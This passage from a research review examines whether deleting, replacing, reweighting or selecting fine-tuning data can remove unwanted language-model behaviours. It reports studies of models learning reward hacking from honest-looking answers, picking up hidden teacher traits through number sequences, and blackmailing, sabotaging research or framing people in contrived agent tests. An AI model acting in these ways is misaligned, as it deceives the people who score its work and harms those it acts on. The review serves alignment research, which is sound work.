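Rosser and Lee trained on 1 percent of the SFT data, which produced a much less reliable assistant than the published model. A short training run may mostly bring out what a model can already do, while a run a hundred times as long is more likely to teach it something new. If so, deletion might work better in full training than it did in their experiment. But a larger dataset also contains more redundant examples, which could make deletion less effective.

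Rosser and Lee's training also differed from Ai2's in using LoRA. With 100 questions per behaviour, noise could hide small improvements. Retraining accounted for most of the time and cost, which limited what they could repeat. They ran the stepwise deletion for only one behaviour and one method.

One reader of the study thought its title was misleading, and Rosser and Lee accept that their results don't apply to filtering pretraining data. Another pointed out that much of Olmo's mid-training data resembles the later SFT data, so the model may have had little left to learn from SFT. Rosser and Lee had the same concern, so they repeated some experiments without mid-training.

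The most specific challenge to the bold-type result comes from a reader who tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that stripping bold from the right training data did reduce it in the model's answers. The reader said the original test had changed only the coding data, whereas Rosser and Lee describe removing every marker from the training data. The reader also couldn't reproduce the original increase from 29 to 96 percent of answers with bold, because the mid-trained model already used it in 69 percent. Different test questions might explain that, and the reader warned that the replication could contain subtle mistakes. Until somebody settles the disagreement, the bold result is weak evidence that a behaviour can survive the removal of every visible example.

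### Preferences passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is more direct evidence that data can carry a trait without any visible sign of it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. It has four steps:

1. Give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) saying that it loves wolves, for example. Then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
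2. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the prompt about wolves.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on the numbers, it did so in up to 50.4 percent. Nief and colleagues got 97.9 percent when they used a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing. When they tested the same student with Qwen's usual system prompt, it mentioned wolves in only 0.9 percent of answers.

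In the standard experiment, the teacher and the student start as copies of the same model, and one explanation for why the student picks up the teacher's preference depends on this. Because the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, a training step that makes the student better at predicting the teacher's numbers also moves the student's parameters partly towards the teacher's preference. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), this argument requires identical starting parameters, though later work requires only that the models' final layers be compatible. But traits that researchers planted in other datasets have survived data filtering and passed between different model families.

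The number sequences also suggest why deleting whole examples works badly. Much of the signal comes from "divergence tokens", the roughly one in ten tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each token in a sequence reflected the teacher's trait. On average, five tokens accounted for 67 percent of the total when the trait was a preference for owls, and 71 percent when it was a tendency to give malicious answers. So a trait can be present in thousands of examples but only in a few tokens of each. An example's score is usually an average over all its tokens, which dilutes the effect of those few.

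*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* ranked both whole examples and single tokens. The researchers trained students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths and compared how often each group named the target animal. When they ranked whole examples for Olmo 3 7B, the two groups barely differed, except when the animal was a dog. Ranking single tokens sometimes worked very well. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, training on only the 10 percent of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest passed on as much of the preference as training on all of them. The results were less clear for elephants, and the researchers found no consistent reason for such differences.

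Selecting the divergence tokens worked best overall, but finding them requires comparable teacher models with different preferences, which someone investigating an unexplained failure is unlikely to have.

Masking a few tokens may not be enough with large datasets. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes training students on 10,000 to 60,000 examples while masking the first token in each example where the teacher differed from the untrained student. This weakened the trait at every dataset size, but the trait's measured strength still rose from 1.1 with the smallest dataset to 7.1 with the largest. Without masking, it rose from 2.0 to 8.5.

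How much this matters for ordinary training is uncertain, because the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. For wolves, the rate was 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. Rosser and Lee used rank 64, so if some of the behaviours they studied came from hidden signals throughout the data, the LoRA might have strengthened those signals. The same doubt doesn't apply to the sycophancy Blank and colleagues studied, because it appears in the model Ai2 released.

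### Learning to cheat from honest answers

The sign of a failure can also be visible in a part of the example that the filter ignores. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score its work. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by writing code that treated the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

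The researchers first encouraged hacking with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. The model special-cased its solution 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones and checked the results with an LLM judge and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples without that system prompt.

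The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original model on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer in its training data was honest. Hacking became less common when the researchers kept the original prompt in the training data.

The reasoning that came before the answers likely explains this. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. The filter kept this example because it checked only the final code. The model mentions the tests in about half of the 146 reasoning traces, states an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and points out that a test is wrong in 20 percent. The training examples left out the prompt that had asked for this, so they taught the model to think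 about passing the tests without being asked.

Subliminal learning could also have contributed, since GPT-4o-mini was learning from its own output. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Because the effect carried over to other models, the researchers concluded that it wasn't purely subliminal. Subliminal learning may still explain part of the effect, since it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini.

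Readers questioned whether the data were free of hacks. The researchers had found and removed two or three that the judge missed, and they saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Some readers suggested training on the code alone, without the reasoning, which the researchers agreed would be valuable. If the model still learned to hack, something in the honest code would have to be responsible. If it didn't, filtering the data based on the reasoning might prevent the failure, though the filter would need a rule for the half of the traces that never mention a test.

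## Does replacing the answers work where deleting them fails?

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to filter unwanted behaviour out of Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, the filtering often worked surprisingly poorly, as it had for Rosser and Lee with Olmo 3. In June 2026 the team published experiments in which replacing a small set of answers removed two behaviours, while deleting the same set did almost nothing.

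### Why the team looked at fine-tuning data

In an earlier study, Google DeepMind applied only the SFT stage to pretrained copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The tests measured how often a model refuses harmless requests or answers harmful ones, how it handles ethical dilemmas, and whether it cheats when asked to optimise a program against a timing script. The team also searched the models' answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts for unwanted behaviours. The SFT-only and production models scored much the same throughout.

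Most of these properties therefore seem to be in place before reinforcement learning begins. One reader suggested that Gemini's safety reinforcement learning might be ineffective, in which case the result is weak evidence about other companies' models. Another asked how much of the behaviour comes from pretraining, which the comparison can't show because both versions of each model had the same pretraining.

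### The same prompts with different teachers

The June study separates the two stages by changing the SFT data and keeping the pretrained model fixed. It follows three behaviours that SFT-only Gemini shows and some other models don't:

- negative emotion, which the team provokes by repeatedly telling the model that it is wrong (an LLM judge rates the intensity from 0 to 10)
- date doubt, where the model is summarising a document from 2026 and expresses disbelief that it really is 2026 (the test has 800 prompts)
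- blackmail, in a version of a well-known and highly contrived test in which an AI agent gets an opportunity to blackmail somebody

Google DeepMind's method, "post-training diffing", needs one training pipeline that produces the behaviours and another that doesn't. The team used the pipelines of Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3. They paired 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data with four sets of answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote a new one. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

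Flash doubted the date and blackmailed after training on Gemini's answers. Neither behaviour persisted when it trained on the original Olmo answers, and the answers from Kimi and GLM gave the same pattern. The prompts and the starting model were identical, so the answers must have made the difference. The students' scores roughly followed their teachers', but the students doubted the date less than their teachers and blackmailed more.

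Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's. It made little difference who wrote the answers, so a new teacher would probably not fix this behaviour. The team suggests that some of Gemini's prompts may lead the teacher to write frustrated answers, or that the prompts may leave the right behaviour unspecified. Pretraining seems to matter too, because Olmo's pretrained model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on Olmo data.

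### Deleting and replacing the same answers

The team then mixed Gemini's answers with the original Olmo ones. When they randomly chose which prompts got which answer, date doubt rose in proportion to Gemini's share. It took fewer Gemini answers to produce blackmail, and the blackmail results were noisier.

They then chose subsets by guessing which answers might matter. For date doubt, an LLM judge picked the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it picked the 540 where either answer contained role-play. The table simplifies the measured rates to whether each behaviour appeared.

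| Answers in the chosen subset | Answers to all other prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers on 5 to 7 percent of the prompts removed the behaviour, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

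The team also tried three other subsets: 210 prompts where at least one of the two answers was a refusal, the 89 of those that came from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 2,327 prompts where an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. None of these changed date doubt more than a random mixture would. Almost all of them changed the rate of blackmail, especially when the team added a few Gemini answers to data that was otherwise Olmo's. Even the 89 WildGuardMix answers, less than 1 percent of the data, made blackmail more common.

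Google DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so answers that pass on the role-playing also pass on the blackmail. The WildGuardMix result doesn't fit this explanation very well, because refusals seem an unlikely source of role-play. The subsets may overlap, though, since people often use role-play to try to get harmful answers from a model.

### Why new answers can do more than deletion

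After the team deleted Gemini's date answers, the other 9,266 Gemini answers were still enough to make Flash doubt the date. When the team replaced the deleted answers with Olmo's, Flash no longer doubted it. Removing Gemini's date answers can't explain the fix, because deletion removed them too. The Olmo answers must have taught Flash something that outweighed the rest of the data.

The nearest-neighbour classifier that mistook a dog for a cat shows how this can happen. Suppose the next few closest photos were also labelled "cat". If the two mislabelled photos were deleted, the classifier would use the next few instead and still answer "cat". Changing the two labels to "dog" would correct the answer, however many other cat photos were nearby.

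A language model that has seen no examples of how to treat a date has to generalise from related examples or from pretraining. Google DeepMind describes this as adjacent behaviour that "leaks in" to fill the gap, and reports the same effect when it filtered negative emotion out of Gemini's SFT data. Replacing the answers avoids this because the model still has examples to learn from. Switching labels in OLMo 2 had a similar advantage over deletion.

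This makes replacement look more like adding good examples than removing bad ones. A useful test would be to keep Gemini's date answers and add Olmo's. If that worked as well as replacing them, developers wouldn't need to find the bad answers, only the kind of prompt on which good answers have the most effect.

Replacing answers is also a better way to look for the causes of a behaviour that has many. Google DeepMind points out that replacement can change the data much more than removing a few examples does, without shrinking the dataset or altering the prompts. The team compares it to activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another instead of setting them to zero.

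Anthropic also found that writing better answers worked better than selecting good ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the blackmail test. An LLM judge had checked that the assistant never took the unethical option. Misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, and removed the instructions before training. These answers included ethical reasoning more often, and training on those generated with the best version of the instructions lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

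The model learned to do unprompted what the teacher had done under instruction, as in the reward-hacking experiment with GPT-4o-mini, but here the instructions encouraged good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues added data to a finished model, so their comparison doesn't test deletion. It does suggest that an answer can pass a filter for bad behaviour and still be a poor example of good behaviour.

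### Seven explanations for failed filtering

Google DeepMind started with seven possible reasons why filtering SFT data might fail:

1. Mild examples of the behaviour get past the filter, and the model generalises from them.
2. The answers carry the behaviour in a hidden form, as in subliminal learning.
3. The model learned about a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and some SFT data tells it that it is this character.
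4. The model infers from the SFT answers what sort of assistant would write them, and an assistant of that sort would also have the behaviour.
5. The SFT prompts don't settle how to act in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining.
6. Certain prompts cause the behaviour by being in the data, even with perfect answers.
7. Pretraining fixed the behaviour, and no SFT data could change it.

For date doubt and blackmail, changing the teacher gave evidence against the last three explanations. Both behaviours disappeared when the answers changed but the prompts stayed the same, so pretraining can't have made them permanent and the prompts alone can't have caused them. For negative emotion, the prompts and pretraining may still have an influence.

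Google DeepMind also doubts that the model simply learned to be "Gemini". A single character acquired in pretraining should have produced all three behaviours, but negative emotion didn't respond to the teacher as the other two did.

The team also counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) weakens that argument. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. Both versions answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both had answered correctly, and trained smaller models, built on different base models, on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the attitude to harm of the version whose answers they were trained on.

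Part of the signal was in the divergence tokens, which made up about 2 percent of the text. Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the difference between the two teachers' students by 59 percent for Granite-4.1-8B and 29 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

There is still good reason to doubt that subliminal learning explains the date result. If the signal were hidden evenly throughout Gemini's answers, replacing any 7 percent of them should have had about the same small effect. But replacing the ones that mentioned dates removed the behaviour.

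The two remaining explanations are mild examples and an inferred character, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim to know which is right. Date doubt rose steadily with Gemini's share of the answers, which Google DeepMind treats as mild evidence for the inferred character. But a random half of Gemini's answers contains about half of its date answers, so the rise would look steady under either explanation. The deletion is more informative, because Flash still doubted the date after the team had deleted every answer in which the judge found a date. Any mild examples would therefore have to express suspicion without mentioning a date, or the judge must have missed them.

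### How far the Gemini result reaches

Google DeepMind presents the study as an informal research update with preliminary results. The team tested all of the mixtures on one pretrained model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found the subsets by guesswork and an LLM judge, not with attribution scores. The study therefore shows that replacement can work when somebody already knows which subset's answers to replace.

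The team also ran the experiment on Olmo's prompts. It hasn't yet tried replacing answers in Gemini's own SFT data, which a developer repairing Gemini would have to do. The other answers there would be far more numerous and might be harder to outweigh.

The blackmail result is also harder to interpret because a model can avoid blackmail by failing to notice the opportunity. Olmo 3 almost never noticed it, so its good score probably reflects a lack of ability. After training on the Olmo answers, Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but it was also the least likely to go through with the blackmail when it did notice. The new answers therefore seem to have changed how Flash responds to the opportunity as well as how often it notices it.

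Date doubt may not be unique to Google's models, either. A reader of the Google DeepMind study ran a quick test on two of Google's open Gemma models and found date doubt in them, but not much more than in a Qwen model. The reader asked the team to publish its test prompts, which would allow a proper comparison.

The same failure can have a different cause in another model. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 blackmailed mainly because its safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools as an agent. In their view, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

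If no training prompt covers the situation, there may be no obvious answer to replace, and developers have to add new data. The most efficient dataset that Kutasov and colleagues found contained conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like situations. The quality of the answers mattered here too. The misbehaviour rate was about 1 percent with the full procedure, but 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

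### What a new teacher passes on

Replacing the answers requires a teacher model without the unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind suggests that developers could train one, for example with reinforcement learning, and pass its good behaviour to later models through SFT. But those models may also learn the teacher's other behaviours.

Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance, the share of test scenarios in which a model gives up some of its goal to avoid a risk of harm to people. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 58.7 percent of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0 percent after learning from the harm-accepting one, though both teachers had answered the same questions correctly. The effect varied with the models involved, and Granite-4.1-8B showed hardly any difference when Mistral-Small-3.2-24B was the teacher.

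They also tried replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

| Share of answers replaced | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

Replacing half of the answers was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B statistically indistinguishable from a student of the unmodified teacher, while Granite needed three quarters. Accuracy on the held-out questions didn't change significantly. These repairs needed far more new answers than the Gemini repairs, probably because it's impossible to tell from a science question whether its answer carries an attitude to harm, so there was no small subset to target.

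Tang and Yen found that paraphrasing the suspect answers with another model didn't remove the teacher's influence. They tried three rewriters, and in every combination the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more harm-avoidant than the harm-accepting teacher's. The choice of rewriter also affected the results. After training on paraphrases of the unmodified teacher's answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance was 14.5 points lower than before training when Ministral-8B was the rewriter, and 18.6 points higher when Granite-4.1-8B was.

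Standard safety tests might not reveal such a problem in advance. The harm-accepting version of Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 24.9 percent of scenarios, compared with 50.6 percent for the unmodified model. Yet the two didn't differ significantly on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. A developer who chose a replacement teacher using those two tests could easily have picked the harm-accepting one.

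## Does reweighting or selecting data by influence repair failures?

Replacing answers requires another model to write better ones, but reweighting or selecting existing examples requires no new text. Selection keeps only the examples from a large pool that seem to help with a chosen task. Both methods can use the same attribution scores as deletion.

### Choosing the weights

Reweighting is a two-level problem. Write T for a target set of cases with correct answers. The aim is to find the weights w that minimise

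L(T; θ(w)), where θ(w) minimises Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

The inner level is ordinary training with fixed data weights, and the outer level compares the models that different data weights produce. In a repair, T would be the failure set, ideally with some cases that the model already handles well, because otherwise the data weights could fix the failure but make the model worse elsewhere. Testing a set of data weights exactly takes a full training run, so researchers usually estimate the effect of each weight with influence functions.

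Removal is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. Selection also fixes how many examples get a 1. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) define the ideal selection as the B examples that give the lowest loss on the target task after training, and note that searching for it directly is impractical.

The model with eight labels and one parameter shows what the values in between can do. Six labels are 1 and keep their full weight, and the two 9s each get a weight of w. The model then predicts

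(6 + 18w) / (6 + 2w)

This is 3 when w is 1, and 1 when w is 0. Suppose 9s do occur in the target set, but only once in sixteen cases, so the best prediction is 1.5. Deleting one 9 gives 2.14 and deleting both gives 1, so no deletion gives 1.5, but a weight of 0.2 does.

The influence formula would have given the wrong weight here. At w = 1 the prediction changes by 1.5 for each unit of w, so the formula implies that lowering the prediction from 3 to 1.5 requires lowering w to 0.

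### When a small weight is better than zero

A soft weight makes sense when the examples are valid but too numerous, as in the case above. It also makes sense when they teach something useful along with the failure, or when the scores are unreliable. If a method flags safe refusals along with unsafe answers, halving the weight of everything it flags at least keeps some of the refusals' effect.

The same property can make the repair fail. If a reduced weight preserves most of what the model learns from a useful example, it probably also preserves most of what the model learns from a harmful one. Halving the weight of both 9s gives 2.14, the same as deleting one. In a large cluster of near-duplicates, a weight of 0.2 on every example should therefore do about as much as deleting a random 80 percent. Deleting that much wouldn't have helped with the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues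 studied, where a random 5 percent of the examples caused as much misalignment as the full set.

Weights also matter less when a network can fit every training example perfectly. The minimum loss is then zero whatever positive weights the examples have, so the network still learns the wrong answer from a mislabeled example. Language models are usually fine-tuned for only a few passes over the data and don't fit it that closely, so weights should affect them more. But for examples that are wrong, a small weight has little advantage over zero.

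### Weights for fairness

Soft weights are well suited to reducing unfairness between groups, because the training examples are often accurate records of real people and the problem is their combined effect. *FairIF* (2022) uses influence functions to find weights that equalise a model's performance on two groups. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for tables of personal data, such as COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

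For each training example, they estimate how deleting it would change the total loss on the disadvantaged group and on the advantaged group. An example is a candidate for a lower weight if the first change minus the second is negative. Write dᵢ for that difference and uᵢ for the reduction in the example's weight, where uᵢ = 1 means complete removal. One version of the method, IFFair-Diverse, then solves

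minimise Σ uᵢ, subject to Σ dᵢuᵢ ≤ λM, with each uᵢ between 0 and 1

Here M is the sum of all the negative differences, so λ sets how much of the possible improvement to aim for. A second constraint of the same form protects overall performance.

This is a linear program with only two constraints besides the limits on each uᵢ, so there is always an optimal solution in which at most two weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. Although the method allows soft weights, it may in practice delete almost every example it changes.

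Yang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets. The table shows four of the results for a small neural network. The gap is the difference in how often the model makes the favourable prediction for two groups (split by race, or by sex for Adult). The simple baseline weights each example by how rare its combination of group and label is, without using influence.

| Dataset | Gap: original | Gap: IFFair | Gap: simple weights | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: IFFair | Accuracy: simple weights |
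|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 16.0 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 62.0% | 61.7% | 59.2% |
| MEPS (use of medical care) | 11.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 78.5% |
| Adult (income) | 19.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 | 84.2% | 84.1% | 80.3% |
| Comm (violent crime) | 43.2 | 38.2 | 32.0 | 81.0% | 79.5% | 74.4% |

IFFair narrowed the gap on every dataset with very little loss of accuracy, though on Adult and Comm most of the gap remained. The simple weights narrowed it more on COMPAS and Comm but lowered accuracy much more. IFFair also lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, on all seven datasets by 0.3 to 2.9 points, a loss that accuracy doesn't fully reflect.

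The improvement was larger with logistic regression, where four measures of unfairness fell by 54 to 82 percent on average. Influence functions are most reliable for models like logistic regression. For the neural network, Yang and colleagues had to approximate influence using only the last layer. They compared IFFair with seven other ways of preparing data, but none reduced the weights of the same number of randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right examples.

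### Weights below zero

The two-level problem allows negative weights. Suppose the eight-label dataset had contained a third 9 that the search missed. Deleting the two known 9s would leave a prediction of 2.14, but giving each of them a weight of −0.5 would lower it to exactly 1, because training would push the model away from the known 9s hard enough to cancel the missed one. It is easy to overcorrect, since a weight of −1 on each would give a prediction of −0.6.

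In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) did something similar to make language models less toxic. They first tried ordinary removal. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to find the documents that most increased the probability of toxic text, deleted them and retrained from scratch. Deleting up to 10 percent of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half lowered it by 33 percent but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 21 percent.

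They then changed both the scores and what they did with them:

1. They subtracted the average gradient for non-toxic text from the one for toxic text, to cancel out common words and punctuation.
2. They scored single tokens, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence.
3. They ranked documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contained and how high the scores were, then selected those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 percent of all tokens.
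4. They trained a new model with the sign of the loss reversed on the selected tokens, which amounts to a weight of −1.

To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations of each prompt, had a classifier score them from 0 to 1, and averaged the highest score for each prompt. These are the results for Pythia-1B, along with its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

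| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Filtering out documents with banned words | 0.458 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Filtering out documents that the classifier finds toxic | 0.375 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.437 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| Steering each output with a reward model | 0.162 | not reported | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

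IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most but did the most damage to the model's general abilities. The damage was greater for Llama-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose from 17.83 to 23.01, than for Pythia-160M. Coalson and colleagues think the larger models were damaged more because they had too little training data for their size. When they instead applied the penalty while further training a finished model, perplexity rose by at most 0.5 percent and toxicity still fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9.

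The measured reduction in toxicity was probably somewhat exaggerated, because the same classifier chose the toxic examples for the search and scored the results. On a different classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, Pythia-1B's toxicity fell from 0.548 to 0.245, a factor of 2.2 rather than 5.

It is also hard to tell how much the attribution contributed, because the filters removed documents while IF-Guide penalised tokens. The comparison therefore changes both the choice of data and the treatment. Penalising tokens that the toxicity classifier flagged, or random tokens, would help to separate the two. The treatment clearly matters, since removing data chosen by influence scores had achieved so little.

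An experiment with the model's activations supports this. Coalson and colleagues computed a direction for toxicity and subtracted it from the IF-Guide model's activations, which should have made the model less toxic. Instead, its toxicity rose to the maximum. This suggests the model had learned to suppress toxic text, which it could not have done just from never seeing any. The penalty therefore seems closer to label switching than to deletion.

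### Selecting data that matches a target

Selection uses the same gradients to look for helpful examples. Xia and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *LESS* (2024), and other researchers later used its scores to look for harmful examples, as Xiao and Aranguri did for OLMo 2. The method first trains the model briefly on some of the data and saves several copies along the way. In the notation of *DeGMatch* (2026), slightly simplified, an example's score is

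score(z) = Σ ηᵢ cos(Γ(z; θᵢ), gᵢ)

where θᵢ is the i-th saved copy, ηᵢ is the learning rate at that point, Γ(z; θᵢ) is the update that the training algorithm would make for example z, and gᵢ is the average gradient on the target examples. To save memory, LESS first compresses both vectors with a random projection. A high score means that a training step on z should also help with the target. There is no Hessian, and the score only estimates the effect of single steps. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, lists fading long-term effects as a known weakness of such one-step methods, along with a bias related to the length of the examples.

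In the original experiments, models trained on the 5 percent of instruction data that LESS ranked highest scored 2 to 5 points higher than models trained on a random 5 percent, and often beat models trained on all the data. The examples LESS selected also tended to require the same kind of reasoning as the target task, while other methods mostly selected examples on the same topic.

Nayak and colleagues tested this more systematically. They sorted a pool of instruction data into ten groups by similarity to a target task, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. When they measured similarity with LESS, training on closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples. Similarity of activations or text embeddings predicted the loss poorly. Gradients from the output layer alone may be enough to predict it. *LESSER* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.86 between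 low loss and a score based on only these gradients, which takes less compute. This is close to the result for LESS.

But a lower loss didn't always mean better answers. The closest group chosen by text embeddings gave better task scores than the closest group chosen by LESS on four of the five tasks, despite its much higher loss. The advantage over random selection also shrank as the number of selected examples grew from 500 to 10,000. When Nayak and colleagues used a different pool, Dolci Instruct, the two kinds of similarity that need less compute matched or beat LESS on task scores. With some models, fine-tuning on even the best selection did no better than skipping fine-tuning.

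Results also depend on how the scores are used to select data. The original LESS rule scores each example by its highest similarity to any target case and selects the highest-scoring ones. This did consistently worse than going through the target cases in turn and taking the best remaining match for each. Nayak and colleagues suspect that the original rule picks examples close to only some of the targets. A repair could go wrong in the same way if the failure set included several versions of the failure and nearly all the selected data addressed one of them.

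They also prove a bound on the loss after selection. Selection can reduce one term, the distance between the selected data and the target examples, but not another, the distance between the target examples and the cases the model will eventually run on. The proof assumes a kind of loss that language models don't use, but the second term describes a real risk for repairs, since a failure set that doesn't represent the failure well will mislead any method that relies on it.

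### One benchmark, three uses of the scores

In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the training texts a model learned them from. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler methods often did as well as attribution.

For fine-tuning, each method selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for a target task, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on those examples. The target tasks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (maths) and BBH (reasoning).

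| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| Word overlap (BM25) | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Activation similarity (RDS+) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

LESS did no better than random selection on any of the tasks, while using eleven times the compute. Jiao and colleagues computed its gradients from one saved copy of the model instead of several, which may have disadvantaged it somewhat. In pretraining, every method beat random selection, but by about one point at most. A classifier that rates how educational a text is did as well as or better than the gradient methods.

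To test how well different methods trace facts, Jiao and colleagues planted false statements in the training data, for example by replacing one company or country with another, and collected test questions to which the model consistently gave the false answer. They then deleted the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each falsehood and retrained. With gradient similarity, Llama 3.1 8B repeated the falsehood only 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for activation similarity and 27 percent for word overlap. Gradient similarity was by far the best method for removing a specific error from this model, although it had been worse than random at selecting data for all three tasks. The gap between methods was much smaller for the two 1-billion-parameter models, and the experiment did not include random removal as a control.

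Detecting bad examples accurately didn't guarantee a repair either. Activation similarity almost perfectly identified the unsafe examples in the 8-billion-parameter model's training data, which came from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. Yet when Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 60 to 74 percent. LESS detected the unsafe examples less accurately, but deleting its top 30 lowered the rate to 55 percent, about the same as training without any unsafe data. Some of these changes are probably noise from retraining.

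### Average scores and one named failure

A better average score after selection is therefore weak evidence that the same method can fix a particular failure. If a model fails on 1 percent of test prompts, a perfect repair raises its accuracy by one point, which is less than the 1.5-point difference on MMLU among the three random selections in DATE-LM. The average can also improve while the failure gets worse. For example, preference training raised OLMo 2's maths score but also taught it to comply with harmful requests.

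Selection also changes far more than a repair should. Keeping the best 5 percent of a dataset discards the other 95 percent, most of which had nothing to do with the failure, and a score for similarity to the target doesn't measure how the selected examples affect other behaviours. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) addresses this by selecting fine-tuning data while controlling how far the model drifts on those other behaviours. It compares its method with LESS using the same compressed gradients, so any difference in the results should come from the selection rule.

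The fairness and toxicity experiments are better evidence about repair because each targeted a specific failure and measured it directly. Both reduced the failure without eliminating it. Deleting whole documents chosen by ordinary influence scores barely helped, but penalising the suspect tokens then produced the larger of the two reductions.

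## Can a model be repaired without retraining it?

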